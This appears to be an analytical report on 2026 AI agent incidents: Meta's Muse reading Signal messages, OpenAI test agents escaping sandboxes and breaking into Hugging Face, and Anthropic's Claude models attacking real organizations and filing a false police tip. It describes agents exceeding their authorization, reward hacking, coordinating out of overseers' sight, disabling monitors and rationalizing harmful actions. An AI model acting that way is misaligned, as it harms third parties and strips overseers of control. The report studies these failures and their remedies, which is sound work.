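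Signal's encryption had not failed. It protects a message in transit between devices, but the recipient's device has to decrypt the message to display it, and software with enough permissions on that device can then read it.

Reuters tested Muse's access to Signal messages with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. When the testers asked for Signal messages, Muse read them on an Android phone and a Mac, using operating-system permissions from its initial setup, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. The same requests failed on an iPhone. The tests confirm that Muse had access, but they don't show how often it reads messages without being asked.

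Meta called the reported cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. According to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, Meta also told Ars Technica that employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have. That could explain some of the odd behavior in the posts, but it is a poor explanation for the access to Signal, because people outside Meta reproduced it.

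The employee's complaint and Meta's defense may both be accurate, because Muse gets access both through connectors, which are Meta's official links to particular apps, and through the operating system. According to Meta's privacy page, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, "You set your permissions per connector". Someone who has never connected Signal would reasonably conclude that Muse can't read it. But operating system permission to read notifications can cover Signal's along with those from other apps, and a user could grant it during setup without thinking of Signal. Crane had similarly discovered that his Railway token allowed more than he realized.

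Google says Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications, which seems to conflict with the colleague's account that access is on by default. Perhaps users tap a button to grant it during setup, among several others, and then forget. If so, their consent would resemble that of Claude Code's users, who approved 97% of prompts.

An earlier case raises the same doubt. In September, Muse handled a Facebook Marketplace listing for Matt Robb. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that someone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had overstepped or had used permission Robb had already given, and Meta was investigating. If a single permission covered all of this, it was too broad, because someone who is happy to let an agent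 negotiate a price may still want to be asked before it gives a stranger his address.

Clearer permission screens would not solve every problem with Muse. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* reports that the Mac app read the technology writer Jason Aten's messages after he had explicitly refused permission, which Meta described as a bug. Aten apparently understood the choice he was given. An employee received two bank balances during a chat about fishing, though he had never discussed banking with Muse. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, meaning that the model had made them up. Reuters could not establish whether these balances were invented or belonged to someone else. If they were invented, no permission setting would have prevented the message.

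### The cost to other people

The employee's sister had not agreed to share her message with an agent. She sent it to one person, on a service she presumably trusted, and it reached the agent because of settings on someone else's phone. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wrote that such capture "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation" (Smalley, 2026, *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*). A user who weighs Muse's convenience against the risk to her own data overlooks the risk to the people she corresponds with, and Muse has no way to ask for their consent.

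On November 20 Signal restricted screenshots to keep AI agents from reading chats. The restrictions were aimed mainly at the assistants built into Apple's and Google's phones, though Signal was also worried about agents like Muse. On iPhones with the latest operating system, Signal now blocks screenshots by default. On Android, where it can't reliably detect every screenshot attempt, it blocks screenshots when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. Users can turn the protection off, and on an iPhone they can pause it for ten minutes.

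One company imposes this restriction on its own users because of other companies' agents. An iPhone owner who has never used an agent now has to change a setting before saving an address or keeping a record of a threat. People who want an assistant to help with their messages must give up the protection, for their contacts as well as themselves.

Whittaker called the remedy "incomplete". Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* reports that the remedy doesn't cover notifications, so it probably would not have prevented the reminder about the sister's message. It also doesn't help when the other person has turned it off, and Signal can't offer reliable protection on Macs.

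Apple can do more, because it controls the operating system. In the same week, it released an update that effectively closed the route Muse had used on the Mac, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). The update also introduced new permissions that give agents similar abilities but come with more warnings. Narrower permissions should help people who read them. But warnings don't help users who have stopped being attentive, as Claude Code's users had. Apple also said that existing permissions would remain in effect, so someone who agreed to too much in September would have to find the setting and change it.

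Signal wants developers to have a simple way to opt their apps out of all processing by AI assistants. For messages, this would protect both people in a conversation even if neither understood a permission screen. Meta would presumably repeat what it told Reuters, that an agent has to see and use a person's computer to work on their behalf. A universal opt-out could make agents much less useful, since a shop or a travel site could block agents that its customers want. The case for an opt-out is much stronger for private messages, where an agent often exposes someone who never chose to use it.

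## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: a fault in the model or in its isolation

Anthropic's advice to limit what an agent can reach before working on its behavior assumes that the limit will hold. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents found a way out, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Observers disagree about whether the sandbox, the model or OpenAI's training was mainly at fault, and each answer supports a different restriction.

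### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI explains in its technical report of August 26 that it switches off the classifiers that block hacking in its products so that it can measure the most a model can do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI (2026) had already said in its first statement on the incident, on July 21, that it reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests for the test.

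The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

The sandboxes had one opening. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a service made by the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages.

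### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble started two months earlier, during training, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

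| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
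| July 4–5 | Used Artifactory so heavily that it went down | Responders found the takeover, took Artifactory offline and began rebuilding it |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 10 | Found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them | OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI had not noticed |
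| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack |

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. They found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and found no access to other customer content. The datasets' names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym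 or to CyberGym, a related test. California's attorney general says there were about 700 agents.

The known damage was small compared with the access the agents had gained. They held credentials for databases, cloud storage and the company's messaging platform, and mostly used them to look for test answers. The access matters more than the damage in deciding how tightly to restrict such a model, because other agents might do something worse with the same credentials.

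The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, but some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a flag would count only if they had found it through the intended weakness. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of the proper solution.

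### Neglected precautions

Security practitioners tend to see the incident as a failure to take basic precautions, and there is considerable evidence for this view. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory login, so a trick that one agent discovered worked for the others. It had also connected an online service to sandboxes that were meant to be offline. On July 19, the agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known operating-system flaw. The same day, agents running a different model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that didn't require a login.

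OpenAI stresses that the agents escaped through previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory. It could not have patched those flaws, but it could have planned for them, because complex software usually has undiscovered flaws and OpenAI was testing these agents on their skill at finding them. A fixed store of approved packages, with no connection to the internet, would have been much harder to escape through. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from these sandboxes and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic, so stricter isolation was possible, though it would have hindered research to some extent.

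Removing so many safeguards at once is also hard to justify. A test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to, so OpenAI had to remove the refusals and the classifiers that block hacking. But auto-review checks individual actions, and OpenAI could probably have adapted it to allow attacks on the assigned software and stop attacks on anything else. OpenAI later ran auto-review on a sample of the July sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

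The failures of supervision look worse than the technical ones. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders who investigated the June 27 alert knew that agents were using Artifactory both to communicate and to get further into the network. The leaders who handled the outage on July 5 did not grasp the importance of either fact. They treated the takeover as a security flaw, blocked the route the agents had used, and let testing resume without addressing the agents' tendency to look for such routes. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6, and less than 48 hours later the agents were back on the internet.

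The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the days without human monitoring "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to the failures of alignment and infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, judges that both companies responded well. That is fair for the response after July 19 but much too generous for the response on June 27, when OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping one test.

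OpenAI and California also disagree about who discovered what. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had found the activity. The California Attorney General's lawsuit over the incident, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. Going by the dates in the technical report, both accounts are incomplete. OpenAI's alert on July 19 revealed the intrusion into its own network. The two companies found the link to Hugging Face the next day, when they compared findings and saw that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

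### Agents that recognized the limits

Alignment researchers emphasize that the agents knew they were exceeding their task, which would make the attack an unauthorized action rather than a mistake. The evidence is better than it was for PocketOS because OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, while Crane had only a confession his agent wrote afterwards in answer to an angry question.

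One agent wrote that it was using a leaked credential to attack an outside company, that this was "arguably unauthorized", and that it still had a goal to reach. Another wrote that its instructions covered the assigned target and not Hugging Face, and paused. When a third agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorization and continued. Some agents refused, including one that described the board's activity as "clearly unethical".

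These notes don't prove that the agents understood their situation as a person would, and a chain of thought can leave out what drove the action. OpenAI also chose which notes to publish, so we can't tell from them how common such doubts were. But before acting, at least some of the agents had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so telling them where the boundary was would not have been enough.

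The events of May are strong evidence against the explanation that these agents might have treated everything within reach as a permitted target because OpenAI had asked them to hack. The agent that first tried to break through Artifactory was filling in a spreadsheet. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine and used them to change the time.

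OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products. This complicates the diagnosis, because the same model can look badly misaligned in a bare test environment and fairly well behaved in a product. Its tendency to attack outside systems evidently depends a great deal on its setting, as Claude Code's overeager behavior did.

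A hundredfold reduction might still not have been enough in July. If it had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have joined in. A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face logins and gave them to all the others. When agents share what they find, the harm depends heavily on whether any agent misbehaves, and much less on how many do. Seven agents would have made slower progress than 700, but preventing agents from communicating would have helped in either case.

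### Rewards for results

The economist Daron Acemoglu blames the use of narrow metrics in training. Models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. If the grader checks only the result, a model that cheats to get it earns the same reward as one that does the work honestly. AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

OpenAI found clear cases in which it had unknowingly rewarded this behavior while training the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. The agent that changed the time on its post was also rewarded. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed off-limits systems more and more often, and serious unauthorized communication between them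 also became more frequent.

The test then gave the model tasks it might be unable to solve, which is where such habits matter most. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the set but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. If agents could have received some credit for reporting that a task was impossible, they would have had much less reason to look for another way in.

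Narrow metrics explain less of what happened after the agents found each other. OpenAI said in July that all the evidence showed models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. By August it had found agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm". No score rewarded this directly. OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorized communication came from other training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. That is still a fault in training, but better graders for hacking tasks would not have removed it.

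Acemoglu's diagnosis is best understood as an explanation of the previous one. The agents exceeded their task in large part because training rewarded results. The remedy for both diagnoses is much the same, to change what training rewards. The disagreement that matters for spending is whether to change the model or its surroundings.

### Inside or outside the model

OpenAI concludes that both the models and their isolation failed. The faults it lists in the models include reward hacking, persisting at apparently impossible tasks, communicating without authorization and adopting other agents' goals. It also admits that it had not extended its product safeguards to internal tests and had responded poorly to early warnings. These admissions are more credible because a company gains little by reporting so many of its own faults.

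OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is less convincing. Impossible tasks had caused trouble since May, the bad habits had been growing during training, and agents had already taken over Artifactory once. California says OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure includes incidents of all sizes, so it doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, but it suggests escapes were fairly common.

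Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that the next investment should go to measures outside the model. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi takes the opposite view. He argues that better infrastructure won't be enough as models improve and that developers need to fix training, though he says nobody knows how to do that.

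His last point is a good reason to start with safeguards outside the model. OpenAI knows how to disconnect a sandbox, watch what its agents write and stop a test, and any of these would probably have prevented the attack. It doesn't yet know how to train a highly capable model that reliably stays within its task. Barriers have limits, though, because these agents were trying to get past them. A company that makes its models better at finding flaws without changing how they tend to behave will have to keep rebuilding its sandboxes.

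### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

OpenAI made changes in all the places where the diagnoses put the fault. It has published almost no figures for what they cost.

| Change | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|
| Shut down the research model and others derived from it | OpenAI can't use them for research. Customers lose nothing, because it never planned to release the main one |
| Reward models for stopping safely on broken tasks and for ignoring unauthorized instructions | Not disclosed. Models might give up too early on tasks that are hard but possible |
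| Stronger sandboxes, with internet access cut or tightly limited | Slower research, by OpenAI's account |
| Monitor agents' reasoning during training and testing | More computing power, and interrupted experiments after false alarms |
| Block ExploitGym | OpenAI loses one measure of how dangerous its models are |
| August pause in training | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer delay to the largest planned run |
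| September pause | Broader than in August, covering training, testing and tool use by the most capable models |

The changes to the model are the least certain to work. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex problems, but the same persistence led agents to keep looking for ways out of the sandbox. A grader that rewards an agent for giving up has to distinguish impossible tasks from those that only look impossible. OpenAI itself apparently couldn't make that distinction for 198 ExploitGym tasks.

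Monitoring looks like a better trade-off. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the alert was real but let the test continue. This rule would have required them to pause it.

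Thirty minutes is still slow compared with how fast the agents acted. On July 11, an agent posted the stolen credentials for others to use only 26 minutes after Hugging Face's server first leaked internal information. OpenAI eventually wants systems that can shut down a test without waiting for a person. These would also stop some harmless experiments, but wrongly stopping a test is less disruptive than wrongly interrupting a customer who is using a product.

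The pauses delayed OpenAI's work more than its other changes did. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The company says only that the setback was significant and included delays to its most advanced research. Customers probably noticed little, since OpenAI began rolling out its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

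OpenAI's published safety policy might have required a longer halt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that the policy commits OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches its critical level of cyber capability before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether the research model had reached that level and received no answer. OpenAI later named Astra as its first model at that level, which implies that it didn't think the research model had reached it. The policy refers to attacks on many well-defended critical systems, so the answer depends partly on whether a break-in at one company is enough. Because OpenAI itself interprets "many", the commitment doesn't restrict the company very much.

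The second pause followed another escape. According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK summarizes it, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already strengthened its sandboxes. Its monitors caught the behavior within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before people stepped in. If this account is right, detection was much faster than in July, when it took more than a week, but the response had not improved as much, and OpenAI's own 30-minute rule had apparently failed.

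OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. California's complaint, filed almost two months later, describes OpenAI as "currently developing" much more advanced models. This suggests some development was under way in November, but it doesn't establish whether the paused work had resumed.

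The monitors may also be unreliable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports, from the state's filing, that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the July incident, the agents had tried to deceive the automatic graders, but none of the tampering OpenAI found had changed the logs that its monitors read. A monitor that agents can switch off is another barrier they can try to get past, so OpenAI will need to keep agents away from its monitors as carefully as it keeps them off the internet.

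### Responsibility in law

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot". For California, the warnings came earlier, in the weeks of escapes before the attack. Bonta later wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

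According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tests its models and by letting agents enter other parties' systems. California also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. It argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

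In early May, OpenAI could reasonably have been surprised that an agent asked to fill in a spreadsheet would try to break through a package service. By July 7, when OpenAI restarted the tests, agents had reached the internet, organized themselves and taken over that same service. OpenAI couldn't have known which flaw they would use next, but it had good reason to expect them to look for one.

California says OpenAI should have followed its own internal policies and had the secure testing environments and constant oversight it assured the public it had. The suit would force the company to put such environments and monitoring in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation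 and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalty depends mostly on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once against both defendants, the maximum is $400,000, which would hardly affect a company like OpenAI. If each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction counts, the maximum is $88 million. A court order about how OpenAI runs its tests could easily cost more than either penalty, because it would apply to future research.

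OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into outside organizations during tests. But if every major lab has identified the problem, that makes it, if anything, more foreseeable.

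The two sides also dispute how open OpenAI has been. Its technical report describes the company's own failures in unusual detail. The California Attorney General says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of more than 80 losses of control, which would mean that outsiders have been judging its safeguards on about a third of the cases.

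Most of the action other states have taken against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT. At least eight had already sued, alleging that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General, for example, alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put releasing products quickly ahead of users' safety. Those cases concern what a chatbot said to people who chose to use it, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

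A coalition of states has demanded information about the July attack without suing. OpenAI had kept the experimental research model in-house, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the company "released" it without adequate safeguards. The error matters for policy because a rule that applied only to released models would not have covered this one, which did most of the damage.

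Bonta rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier has made a comparison with a dog's owner. We don't excuse an owner because the dog decided to bite, and an agent's decision to attack Hugging Face doesn't excuse OpenAI either.

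The comparison leaves open how strict the owner's duty should be. In California, a dog's owner generally has to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation however careful it had been, whereas a negligence rule would require compensation only if OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. The missed warnings would be central to deciding whether it had. OpenAI's position is worse than the usual dog owner's in one respect, because it trained the model and rewarded some of the behavior that led to the attack.

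The stricter rule might discourage some testing that makes models safer, because a company that never looks for dangerous skills can't have an accident while measuring them. But if it released a model with those skills, it would still be liable for what the model did afterwards. The rule's main advantage is that a court would not have to decide whether the sandbox, the model or the training was at fault. The developer would pay for the harm in any case, and could choose the cheapest restriction that prevented it. California is asking for something more specific, an order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. These are measures outside the model, and OpenAI would have to pay for them even if it found that changing the training worked better.

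## Anthropic's test incidents of 2026: what was changed in the tests and in the models

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, where it found that Claude models had also broken into outside organizations. The models had not needed to escape, because the test machines had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about. Anthropic later found milder misbehavior in tests where it had put the models online on purpose. It might have to give up those tests if it removed their internet access, whereas closing an accidental connection has almost no downside.

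### Break-ins during tests

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. Each happened in a capture-the-flag exercise built by a company called Irregular, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

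In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so it attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organizations, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

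The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own exercise impossible by giving the target machine a duplicate network address. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to end the task but had no way to do so, and then broke into someone else's machine. A working way to quit would probably have prevented this break-in with almost no downside. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other case as serious.

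### From a faulty test to a faulty model

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, so they could arguably have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, which was its newest, had stopped without prompting.

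By September, Anthropic had revised both judgments. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The confession of PocketOS's agent is weak evidence for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers had since restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result without the history of the task were much more likely to recognize a real system.

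Anthropic concluded that the model had shown biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about harm. The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it went on attacking in most of the reruns. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often, so a clear statement of scope would probably have helped. It is less certain that this would have helped Mythos 5. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

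Both diagnoses can be true. Anthropic still believes isolated test machines would have prevented all four incidents. But the small number of incidents doesn't show that the models held back, because most runs probably didn't have both an open connection and a target the model couldn't reach. When Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

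### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Isolation works less well when a test needs the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. On October 9, Anthropic published a post, *Investigating unintended model actions*, describing things its models had done on real websites.

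Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and exploited the flaw to run the calculations there. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to get data that normally costs money. Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction when it should stop.

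The police tip looks more like a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

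The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had begun reviewing its hacking tests five days after the tip, but the review was a search for models that had got online when they shouldn't have, and Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be online.

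Withholding Anthropic's most capable models would not have prevented the tip, since Haiku 4.5 was one of its weaker models. A rule against submitting forms might not have been enough either. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. A practice copy of the website would have been safer, provided the model couldn't reach the original. In one test, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it.

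Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but the police tip had little impact because it went to spam and never reached investigators.

### What Anthropic paused and what it lost

| What Anthropic paused | When | What resumed | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on most new product features | From April | Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer | Later features for customers |
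| Hacking tests of its models | From July 23 | Internal and external tests, by August 31 | Less than six weeks of test results |
| Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, after the July findings | Most reinforcement learning by August 31, though some high-risk environments stayed closed | Slower training on those tasks |
| Live internet access in all internal evaluations | From October 9 | Access returns once Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable | Realistic tests of work on the web |

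Anthropic began the staff transfer before it knew of any of these incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its post of August 31, explains that in April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It feared that well-resourced attackers would target its models and that its own use of agents had outgrown its defenses. If the engineers were away for two to three months, the move took about 25 to 38 engineer-years away from product work. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those in other companies' environments. The January break-in had already happened, unnoticed, in one of these evaluations.

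Anthropic has published no figures on how much the later pauses disrupted its work. The pauses probably didn't delay its releases by much, because Mythos 5.1 was already among its production models by September 9. If Anthropic had halted hacking tests for a long time, it would eventually have had to delay new models or release them with less testing, because it uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

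Before restarting its internal hacking tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to verify before each test that the sandbox is offline, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Partners should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give a model a reason to think that the real systems it finds are simulated. These precautions take some time but should leave the tests about as informative as before.

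Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. It says the new blocking monitors reliably catch such behavior, while the auto-mode classifier from Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed Mythos 5's attack because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. The auto-mode classifier is never shown such explanations. But reasoning can also provide evidence of wrongdoing, as it did when OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A developer could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions.

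The October restriction may reduce what Anthropic learns from testing by more than the earlier pauses did. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Customers use Claude on live websites, and Anthropic will now know less about how a new model behaves there before releasing it. The company says its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions stopped all the reported cases in testing. This is weak evidence that the tools would stop other cases, because Anthropic presumably built them with the reported ones in mind.

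### Fewer escapes by a more capable model

Pausing tests doesn't change how a model tends to behave. Training might, and Anthropic's results for its later models are encouraging. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so a well-behaved model should leave them unsolved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports how often each model used credentials or files that were outside the sandbox:

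| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for Mythos 5.2 staying inside its sandbox. It rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

These scores alone don't show that a model can leave the sandbox less often and keep its skills, because Opus 5.5 left it about as rarely as Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 is a better comparison because it left the sandbox about seven times as often as Mythos 5.2. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery metrics. This is a customer's report, not a controlled test, but the blogger thezvi also finds a large gain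 over Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

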